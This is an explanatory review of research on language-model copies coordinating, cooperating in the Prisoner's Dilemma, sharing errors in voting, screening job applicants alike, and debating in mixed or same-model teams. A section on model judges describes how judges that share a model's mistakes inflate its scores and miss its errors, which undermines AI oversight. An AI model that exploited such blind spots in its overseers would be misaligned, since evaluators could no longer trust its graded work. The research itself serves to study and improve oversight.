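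The models behaved as though they shared a natural convention with their copies, but they had none. One plausible reason is that each instance of Alice sees only one animal. An instance that sees a cat may think turning the light on obviously means "cat", while one that sees a dog may think it obviously means "dog". Each is right that a copy in its position would agree, but Bob has to interpret the light without seeing either animal. To check whether the signal works, Alice would also have to consider what she would have done if she had seen the other animal, and how she would interpret the light in Bob's position.

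Knowing that a partner is a copy therefore helps only if the model already has a usable convention. Gemini 3 Pro had one because it consistently used the same light code. The other models had less reason for caution once they knew their partner was a copy, but they still had no convention to rely on.

### Giving copies a way to divide the work

Yuan and colleagues tested whether a label is enough for copies to divide their work. In their game, DivvyBench, two agents have ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table, and they choose at the same time without communicating. In one version, an agent takes a target only if the other agent doesn't choose the same one. In another, both agents have to choose the same target to take it. All the agents in the main experiments run Qwen3.5-35B.

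In the version where agents had to divide the targets, calling one agent Leader and the other Follower did not help by itself. The labels did not assign targets to either agent. With the model's temperature (the setting that controls its randomness) at zero, the pairs never finished a game. Both agents chose the same target, collided, changed their minds in the same way and collided again.

Choosing at random could not make up for this. To take eight targets in the minimum of four steps, the agents must choose different targets at every step, with eight, six, four and then two left. Agents with nothing to distinguish them have, at best, chances of 7/8, 5/6, 3/4 and 1/2 of doing so, which multiply to 27%.

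The researchers then added instructions for reasoning about the scene, which they call Theory of Scene. An agent first considers whether the roles already determine who does what. It then works out whether each target needs one agent, needs several at once, or has to wait for an earlier step. Finally, it plans how to divide the work among the whole team and takes the part that belongs to its role. For example, both agents might list the balls in the same order, with the Leader starting at one end and the Follower at the other.

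With these instructions, a simple label was enough. The table shows how often pairs took all eight targets when they had to divide them.

| What distinguishes the agents | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| The names A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| The names Leader and Follower | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

When the agents had to choose the same target, they succeeded every time in all nine conditions.

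Other differences between agents can help them divide targets but make it harder for them to meet. Yuan and colleagues showed this by giving one agent the list of targets in reverse order. The table compares three kinds of instructions, all with the Leader and Follower labels and a temperature of 0.7.

| Instructions | Divide targets, same list | Meet at targets, same list | Divide targets, reversed list | Meet at targets, reversed list |
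|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason about the scene and act | 40.7% | 96.7% | 94.7% | 0% |
| Predict the partner, then respond | 72.7% | 86.7% | 85.3% | 1.3% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 93.3% |

With the basic instructions, agents tended to choose the first target on their list. Reversing one list more than doubled their success rate at dividing targets and reduced their success rate at meeting to zero.

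Agents told to predict their partner's choice were right over 90% of the time when they had to meet, but only about 30% of the time when they had to divide. As in the corridor problem, an agent that predicts its copy's choice and avoids it should expect the copy to do the same.

Pairing different models had less effect than reversing a list. With the basic instructions, Qwen3.5-35B and Gemma 4 26B divided the targets in 53.3% of games, compared with 40.7% for two copies of Qwen and 48.7% for two copies of Gemma. With Theory of Scene, the mixed pair succeeded in every game, and in nearly every game when only one agent had those instructions.

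Hayler and colleagues' coordination principle, which excludes any role assignment that the players could swap, did less well here. Pairs that used it divided the targets in 57.3% of games. Two copies need an arbitrary rule such as "the Leader starts at the top", but the principle excludes such rules.

Theory of Scene may have had an advantage in DivvyBench because its instructions name the distinctions the researchers built the game on. Its benefit was smaller in Overcooked, which the researchers did not design. In that game, pairs using Theory of Scene served 1.67 times as many dishes as pairs with the basic instructions, and pairs that predicted their partners served 1.41 times as many.

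### Naming a winner

Copies can also avoid the limit by answering a different question, namely which of them should get a contested goal. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) had two to six simulated robots divide up goals on a grid, with as many goals as robots. Each robot ranked the goals, and the robots exchanged their rankings once. When several wanted the same goal, each asked its own copy of a language model which robot should have it. The prompt stated that the others were identical models deciding independently.

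If every copy asks "should I take this goal?", they may all answer yes. If the robots are numbered, the copies can instead ask "should robot 1 or robot 2 take it?" They can then all give the same answer and still end up with different goals, so the task becomes one of matching answers rather than splitting roles.

The copies also had a good reason to prefer one answer. In the researchers' example, robot 1 is 3 steps from the disputed goal and 5 from the alternative, while robot 2 is 4 steps from the disputed goal and 8 from the alternative. The team finishes in 8 steps if robot 1 takes the disputed goal and in 5 if robot 2 does, so both copies can work out that robot 2 should take it.

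The researchers ran seven open models on 100 maps, five times each, which produced 8,511 conflicts. Copies of five of the models agreed on a winner at the first attempt in more than 90% of their conflicts. The rate was 99% for Gemma 4 12B and 96.6% for Gemma 4 E4B, which had done badly in the battle of the sexes. It was only 60.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, not far above the 50% that two robots would achieve by tossing coins. If the copies disagreed twice, the program picked a winner at random.

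With every model, teams finished faster on average than they did under a rule that gave each disputed goal to the lowest-numbered robot. Gemma 4 E4B teams averaged 13.74 steps, compared with 14.37 under that rule and 13.17 under the best possible assignment. The prompts gave the distances and payoffs, so the copies may have agreed because they made the same calculation rather than because they knew they were copies. Different models could have made that calculation too, but the experiment did not include mixed teams.

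### Copies that can talk

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) found that communication often isn't enough for copies to coordinate, even though it lets them agree on a convention before they act. The study tested 32 language models on six-by-six mazes. Each model first solved mazes alone, with either a complete map or two maps that each hid a different half of the cells. It then worked with a copy of itself, and each copy had one of the two incomplete maps. The copies could talk freely for up to 50 turns, but they had to agree on every move.

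The score is the share of the route to the goal that the agents completed. Most models scored above 0.5 when working alone with a complete map, and half of them were nearly perfect. About a third did significantly worse when still working alone but with two partial maps. Almost all did even worse when they had to work with a copy, although the two copies together had the same information as the model working alone. GPT-5 was an exception and lost very little, even in larger mazes.

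Copies of a model can use incompatible conventions even though they have the same weights and can talk to each other. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first gave positions as row and then column, without saying so, and the second read them as column and then row. The copies did not notice the problem immediately because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same either way.

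Better pairs usually settled such matters at the start. When OpenAI's o3 spoke first, it defined a coordinate system, stated its starting position and asked for the missing cells. Davidson and colleagues found that pairs which established such common ground scored higher, but did not directly test whether this caused the higher scores. The first speaker also influenced the second. A pair of o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini began, partly because o3 then copied its partner's less careful style.

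The table compares pairs of copies with mixed pairs. The last column gives the scores for the two speaking orders.

| Models | Two copies of the first | Two copies of the second | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.77, 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.63, 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.71, 0.61 |
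| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.54, 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.35, 0.36 |

When two different models were paired, they mostly scored between what each model scored with a copy of itself, so the partners' skill mattered more than whether they were identical. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy than with each other. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, did better with some other models than with a copy, because two copies sometimes kept confirming the previous move instead of proposing the next one.

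Copies disagreed less than mixed pairs. After Davidson and colleagues adjusted for the models' strength and developer, the odds of any disagreement in a conversation were 0.6 times as high for copies. If mixed pairs disagreed in half of their conversations, copies would disagree in about 38%. But less disagreement does not necessarily mean better teamwork. Conversations started by a weak model also tended to contain fewer disagreements, and Grok 3 mini did well with weaker partners partly because it challenged their mistakes.

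What agents tell each other may matter too. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* that a proposed move leaves out how confident the agent is and why. They show that in a simple three-round theoretical game, agents who exchange only their preferred actions choose differently from fully informed agents a quarter of the time, while agents who exchange exact probabilities recover all the relevant information. In the maze, the probabilities that language models stated were often no more useful than proposed moves, but they became more useful after the researchers corrected the biases in them.

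### Cooperation when interests conflict

In the experiments on Cat and Dog, target division, robots and mazes, the partners wanted the same result. The Prisoner's Dilemma tests whether copies also cooperate when each could gain at the other's expense. The table shows example payoffs for one player.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 |

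A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the partner does, but two players who defect get 1 each, while two who cooperate get 2 each. Both players know that mutual cooperation would be best for them jointly, yet neither has a reason to cooperate if the partner's choice is fixed.

A copy might instead reason that its partner will choose whatever it chooses, so each will get 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it doesn't, and it should therefore cooperate. Evidential decision theory supports this argument, because it treats an agent's own choice as evidence about its partner's choice. Causal decision theory rejects it, because choosing to cooperate does not make the partner cooperate.

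*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) extends the evidential argument to partners that are only partly alike. Let *b* be the probability that the partner would make the same change of plan. With the payoffs above, a player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation expects 2*b*, which is more than the 1 from continuing to defect if *b* is above ½. A player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection expects *b* + 3(1 − *b*), which is less than the 2 from continuing to cooperate under the same condition. So if *b* is above ½, only mutual cooperation is stable.

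They also prove that, by this reasoning, exact copies should play whichever shared strategy gives the best result when everyone uses it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that strategy is to cooperate, despite the players' conflict of interest. In a role-splitting game without labels, identical players have no way to decide who takes which role, so the best shared strategy is for each to toss a coin, and they still fail half the time.

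The researchers then gave nine language models a score from 0% to 100% for their similarity to the other player, and recorded ten decisions at each level. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a score, six of the nine always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%.

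The other three models responded differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level, and often reasoned that it had no control over the other player. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% when the similarity score was 80%, but it always defected at 100%. Some models therefore always cooperated when told that their partner was effectively a copy, while others never did.

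The models that cooperated did not appear to give weight to their partners' interests. Their written reasoning regularly mentioned maximising their own payoff and seldom mentioned the total for both players. As the similarity score rose, their goals stayed the same, but they increasingly treated the partner's choice as predictable from their own.

They were also bad at judging whether a score meant anything. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In another test, five models were told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally treated this score as meaningless, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it was 100%.

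Kundu and colleagues also gave pairs of models similarity scores based on their actual answers to questions. In this version, the average payoff would be 1 if everyone defected and 2 if everyone cooperated. The models averaged 1.73 when the score measured how often they agreed on moral questions, and 1.02 when it measured agreement on very difficult academic questions, where they agreed much less. But when each model judged the similarity itself, using the other's answers to the same academic questions and its explanations, the models rated themselves as much more alike and averaged 1.62.

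## Shared mistakes among language models

Copies of a model are good at choosing the same meeting place because they tend to choose alike. The same tendency is a disadvantage when they vote on a question that has a right answer, because a majority can outvote one member's mistake only if most of the others have not made the same mistake.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose five voters each get 70% of two-option questions right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

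$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k}\approx 0.84$$

If the five always give the same answer, the majority is right only 70% of the time, no better than a single voter. Many groups lie in between. Suppose that with probability 0.6 all five copy one answer, and that otherwise they vote independently. The majority is then right with probability

$$0.6\times 0.70+0.4\times 0.84\approx 0.75$$

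so the group keeps only 40% of the gain from voting.

Researchers often summarise such a group by its effective number of voters,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

where *n* is the number of voters and *r* is the average correlation between two voters' errors. To calculate *r*, score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The correlation is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when two voters are wrong on exactly the same questions. In the copying example *r* is 0.6, so the five voters count as about 1.5. Adding voters helps less and less, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is about 1.7.

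*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes three trading signals from language models with an *r* of 0.96, which made them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as one signal alone. The majority of three independent signals with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

The formula assumes that all voters are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. It also measures how noisy the average vote is, not how often the majority is right. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of repeated attempts at competition mathematics, gives an example in which *r* is 0.3 and eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. With the same *r*, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single attempt. For example, a model might be right 95% of the time on half of a set of two-option questions and 45%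 of the time on the other half. A single attempt would then be right 70% of the time on average, and *r* between attempts would be about 0.3. The majority of very many attempts would be right on the first half and wrong on the second, for an accuracy of 50%.

Pairwise correlations are also a poor guide to how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that two groups can have the same accuracies and pairwise correlations but different rates of unanimous failure. On a mathematics test, 67 models all failed the same 5.2% of problems, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The estimate rests on only 17 problems.

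### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues measured shared mistakes across hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM, and had models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For pairs of models on the leaderboards, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

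| Dataset | Models | Items | Same wrong answer when both wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 questions with four options | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Résumés | 20 | 1,800 pairs of résumé and job | not applicable | not applicable |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would by chance. For the résumés, the researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand and measured each model's error as the difference between its rating and theirs. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

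The agreement rates in the table cannot be used as *r* in the formula, because they cover only the questions that both models got wrong, whereas *r* measures whether the models tend to get the same questions wrong. If two models make mistakes on unrelated questions but always pick the same wrong option when both fail, their agreement rate is 1 and their *r* is 0. These values are reversed if the models fail on exactly the same questions but always pick different wrong options. Both quantities matter when a question has several options, because wrong votes do less harm when they are spread over different answers.

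Kim and colleagues then looked for what made some pairs of models more alike than others. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company raised the agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, where the architecture is often secret, coming from the same company raised the rate by only 2.2 points.

More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. On HELM, when two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, they chose the same wrong option about 13.5 percentage points more often, out of the questions both got wrong, than two models of average accuracy did. On Hugging Face, the difference was about 5 points. These effects remained after the researchers controlled for company and, where known, architecture, so accurate models from different companies also tend to choose the same wrong answers. In one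 extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

### Other measures and newer models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Theirs includes questions that the models got right, and it uses the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its final choice. Two models that split 51–49 and 49–51 between two options therefore count as similar, even though their top answers differ. The measure is

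$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the probability that the two models give the same answer, averaged over the questions, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. If the models are right with probabilities *a*₁ and *a*₂ and each question has *k* options, then

$$c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+\frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1}$$

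Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them if their answers were independent. If they agree on 75%, κ is about 0.28.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty was not the main cause of the rise. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

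Two studies from 2026 measured *r* itself. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Chen calculated *r* for 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a mixture of tests and on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions.

| Study and task | Same developer | Different developers |
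|---|---|---|
| Kohli, relation between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixture of tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The differences are small. By the formula, nine voters with an *r* of 0.53 count as 1.7 independent voters, and nine with an *r* of 0.46 count as 1.9. Kohli's nine models counted as about 2.2. The three most similar pairs of models all came from different developers. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness barely changed *r*, but asking the models to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46.

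A lower correlation may also do little to reduce the number of mistakes that two models share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, both accept it with probability

$$p_1p_2+r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

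If two models each have an error rate of 25%, lowering the correlation between their errors (*r*) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared mistakes from 13% to about 11%. Lowering both error rates to 20% while *r* stays at 0.36 reduces them to just under 10%. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity and found average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. Shared mistakes were only slightly less common across families, occurring on 8.9% of false claims compared with 9.8% within families. With a second way of reading the same activity, shared mistakes were slightly more common across families.

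Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied which pairs of models share the most mistakes. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and asked each question five times. For each pair, they used the other 36 models' wrong answers to estimate how often two models that are both wrong would choose the same answer by chance. Agreement on a wrong answer that most models choose is therefore treated as chance agreement.

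They then compared the models' replies to 100 unrelated, open-ended prompts by compressing pairs of replies together, since texts with more patterns in common compress into less space. Pairs of models whose replies had less in common also shared fewer mistakes on all ten benchmarks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The link is modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22, and about half that when they used other measures of meaning. The method can show which pairs are unusually alike, but not how alike the 38 models are as a group, because a mistake they all make is counted as chance agreement.

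### Repeated answers from one model

Copies of one model can answer the same question differently, but on some questions they almost always give the same answer. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, asked GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions 1,200 times each, shuffling the options and leaving out the passage that each question was about, so the model had to guess. On three of the nine, it chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time.

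*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) analysed GPT-4.1's answers to GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Each run had 50 answers per question. In four sets of results, the most common answer was wrong 42% to 60% of the time. If the answers had been independent, each with the model's average chance of being correct, this would have happened less than 1% of the time in three of the sets and 8.8% in the fourth.

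The researchers then simulated answers that were independent except that the model had a fixed preference among the wrong answers to each question. The simulation accounted for 81% to 93% of the agreement behind GPT-4.1's wrong majorities in science, and 59% to 78% in competition mathematics, which has no answer options. For five open-weight models, it accounted for nearly all the agreement in both subjects. Repeated answers from one model are therefore much like independent samples with the same bias. Taking more of them shows more clearly which answer the model favours, but not whether that answer is right.

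These preferences are hard to change with different instructions. *Model Capability Dominates* tested giving each attempt its own strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. Changes to the prompt moved the score by about two points at most, while switching from a weaker model to a stronger one raised it by eight.

The preferences of models from different companies coincide only some of the time. On HELM, when two models were both wrong, they gave different answers 40% of the time, and those disagreements could alert someone to a problem. A mixed group can expose some mistakes that copies of one model would repeat, but whether it is more accurate also depends on how good its members are.

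### Flawed questions and tempting answers

Kim and colleagues calculate the chance figures in their table as if a mistaken model were equally likely to choose any wrong option. On real tests, some wrong options are much more tempting than others, and sometimes the answer key is wrong, so models might agree even if they are not especially alike.

Bradley found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option that the answer key marked wrong. Six of the seven had an incorrect key or more than one correct option. Such flawed questions are rare, but they could help explain why accurate models look more alike. As models make fewer ordinary mistakes, flawed questions account for a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

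Models share mistakes more often when a question offers tempting wrong options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested four models from different companies. All four gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of questions from MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten options, and on none of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition in which contestants work out a number instead of choosing an option. The panel's most common answer was right about equally often on the two tests (46% and 43%), so the difference does not simply reflect more mistakes on MMLU-Pro.

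Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboard data to allow for difficulty. They borrowed a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model *j* judges answer option *i* correctly is

$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i)$$

Here θ<sub>j</sub> is the model's ability, *d*<sub>i</sub> is how easy the option is to judge, *a*<sub>i</sub> is how sharply the option separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Each option has its own difficulty, so the method treats a tempting wrong option as hard for every model. On HELM, this adjustment removed most of the excess correlation between models, and for some pairs turned it from strongly positive to slightly negative.

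However, the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so it is hard to distinguish a difficult question from a mistake that all the models share. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared to err independently, but the correlation among them reappeared once the analysis included other companies' models, some of which got the same questions right. The researchers concluded that the HELM data cannot settle the matter. In the Hugging Face data, which cover a wider range of models, the models formed two clusters that matched their developers and families better than their strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues took this as evidence that some of the similarity was real.

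Other studies measure difficulty without using the models. Kohli measured each item's difficulty by the disagreement among 100 people who had answered it. Shuffling each model's errors among items of similar difficulty reduced *r* from 0.39 to 0.06, so this kind of difficulty explained little of the correlation. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent voters. However, the questions that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for language models.

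Gorbett and colleagues found shared mistakes that errors in an answer key could not explain. They showed models opposite claims separately, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers used such contradictions to identify between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted.

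Models also fail on the same questions when they have no answer options to choose from. When Chen asked GPQA-Diamond questions in a free-response format, every model tested failed on the same 12.7% of them, though their wrong answers may have differed. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction. The human figures also come from different questions, which limits the comparison.

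Tempting wrong options probably explain much of why models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice tests, but not all of it. Similarities between two models' replies to unrelated prompts helped Tieman and Markou predict which pairs shared mistakes, and tempting options alone would not explain that link. When a group of models votes for a wrong answer, the remedy depends on the cause. A different model may avoid a mistake that comes from shared training text, but it is less likely to avoid one that would tempt almost any reader.

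### Judges that share a model's mistakes

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, and the judge will accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right and a second model gets 60 right. Both are right on 55, only the second model is right on 5, and both are wrong on 15. If the judge marks the second model's answers by comparing them with its own, it accepts the 55, rejects the 5, and accepts any of the 15 on which both chose the same wrong option. If they agree on a third of those 15, the second model scores 60, which happens to be its true score. If they agree on 60%, it scores 64.

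Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company or architecture to judge other models' leaderboard answers. The judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company or architecture. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

Choosing a judge from another company does not necessarily solve the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-response answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them on κ, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because more accurate models tend to resemble good judges, but after controlling for accuracy the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71%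 of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

### Applicants whom every employer rejects

If employers screen applications with similar models, shared errors may also lead them all to reject the same underrated applicant. Kim and colleagues simulated this with their résumé ratings, giving each firm the same job description and having it interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used 20 different language models, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same ranking, 75% would get none. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable for the job rather than underrated.

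The results differed when the researchers simulated hiring as well as interviews, with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each had one vacancy. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, because the same people received many offers and could choose among them. The firms did worse, since they were less likely to hire the applicants whom human raters had scored highest. The firms did best when they all drew on the same five recent models, one from each of five companies. These models made more similar errors than randomly selected models did, but they were also more accurate.

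Using one model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Applicants who applied to 30 firms were about twice as likely to be hired as those who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

Kathleen Creel and her co-authors argue that rejecting the same people everywhere is unjust. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) explains that Creel's version of the argument depends on there being an easily adopted alternative that reduces such exclusion instead of moving it to other people. The paper therefore looks at who ends up with a job, not only at who passes the first screening. Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation had 30 vacancies whichever models the firms used, so more varied models could change who went without a job but not how many people did. Creel's argument is stronger where places are not scarce. For example, if every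 bank wrongly refuses the same creditworthy borrower, that person loses a loan and nobody else necessarily gains one.

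## Mixed and same-model teams in voting and debate

In multi-agent debate, several language models read one another's answers before they vote, so agents that started with bad answers can switch to good ones. Whether mixed teams do better depends heavily on what researchers compare them with.

### How a debate works

Du and colleagues introduced the standard debate procedure in 2023. Several agents, often three, answer the same question separately. In the next round, each agent receives the question again along with the other agents' full answers, including their reasoning, and writes a new answer that may keep or change its earlier one. The agents revise at the same time, so none sees another's revised answer until the round is over. After a fixed number of rounds, the most common answer becomes the team's answer. Some versions replace the vote with a judge model or give the agents roles,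 such as a devil's advocate who must disagree.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, describe an exchange in which three agents were asked what someone feels while having fun. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading the others' answers, one of the first two switched to "laughter" and the third switched to "pleasure".

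### What to compare a team with

Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and two others answer 70% correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority of the three is right with probability

$$0.9\times0.7^2+2\times0.9\times0.7\times0.3+0.1\times0.7^2\approx0.87$$

The members average about 77%, so a study that used this average as its baseline would report a ten-point gain from mixing. But the best member would have scored 90% alone.

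Even this comparison favours the team, because the team gives three answers and the best member only one. It is fairer to ask the best model several times and take its most common answer, a method called self-consistency. If the 90% model's mistakes were independent across three answers, the majority would be right 97% of the time. Repeated answers from one model share many mistakes, so the real gain is smaller, but a mixed team still has to beat the best model's majority answer.

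Debate also costs more than the number of answers suggests, because the agents have to read as well as write. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for comparing teams with single agents at equal cost, works out how many separate answers would use as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) as one debate. For *K* agents and *T* rounds, including the first, the number is

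$$KT+(T-1)K(K-1)r$$

The first term counts the answers the agents write. The second accounts for the tokens they use to read the other agents' latest answers, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one ordinary attempt (question plus answer). If *r* is ½, a debate with three agents and two rounds uses as many tokens as answering the question nine separate times, although the agents write only six answers.

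### Gains over the average

Zhang and colleagues tested five debate procedures on nine benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They first tested teams made up of copies of a single model, using four models in turn. Each procedure clearly beat a single agent, told to think step by step, in at most 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

They then tried mixing models in four of the procedures. Each time an agent had to write an answer, the program chose GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B with equal probability, so an agent could run one model in the first round and the other in the second. The table shows average scores over the nine benchmarks.

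| Debate procedure | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama 3.1 70B only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Minds | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 |
| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |

With every procedure, the mixed team beat the average of the two same-model teams. The gain was 4.6 points for Society of Minds, the simplest procedure and the one described above. Mixed teams had a higher overall average than teams of the stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, with three of the procedures, but a lower one with AgentVerse. Even with Society of Minds, the mixed team beat the better same-model team on only four of the nine benchmarks. On MATH, for example, it scored 71.1, while the GPT-4o-mini team scored 75.4.

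Zhang and colleagues compared the mixed teams only with same-model debates and with the average of the two models reasoning alone. They did not include a vote over repeated answers (self-consistency), and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that the study reports neither matched tokens nor matched cost. Zhang and colleagues' earlier results for GPT-4o-mini allow a rough check. A single step-by-step answer from that model averages 77.0 over the nine benchmarks, slightly above every mixed team. On the seven benchmarks where voting is possible, self-consistency with GPT-4o-mini averages 80.4, and the mixed Society of Minds team averages 80.0.

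This check puts the debates at a slight disadvantage, because Society of Minds and ChatEval did not tell agents to reason step by step. Adding that instruction improved both same-model and mixed teams. Still, the results show that mixing models improved debate, but not that a mixed debate is better than using GPT-4o-mini well.

### Mixed teams against the best same-model team

In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared mixed teams with the best and worst same-model teams. Each team had three agents, drawn from a pool of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers tested standard debate, an adversarial version with a devil's advocate, and a version in which each agent uses a different method of reasoning.

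| Debate procedure and type of question | Worst same-model team | Mixed team | Best same-model team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, text | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Adversarial, text | 45.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| Different methods, text | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Standard, images and text | 29.3 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Adversarial, images and text | 27.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| Different methods, images and text | 26.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 |

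In four of the six comparisons, the mixed team fell between the worst and best same-model teams. It tied with the best team once and beat it once. Mixing therefore protected well against choosing a bad model, especially on questions with images, where the worst model was very weak. Someone who already knew which model was best would usually have gained nothing by mixing.

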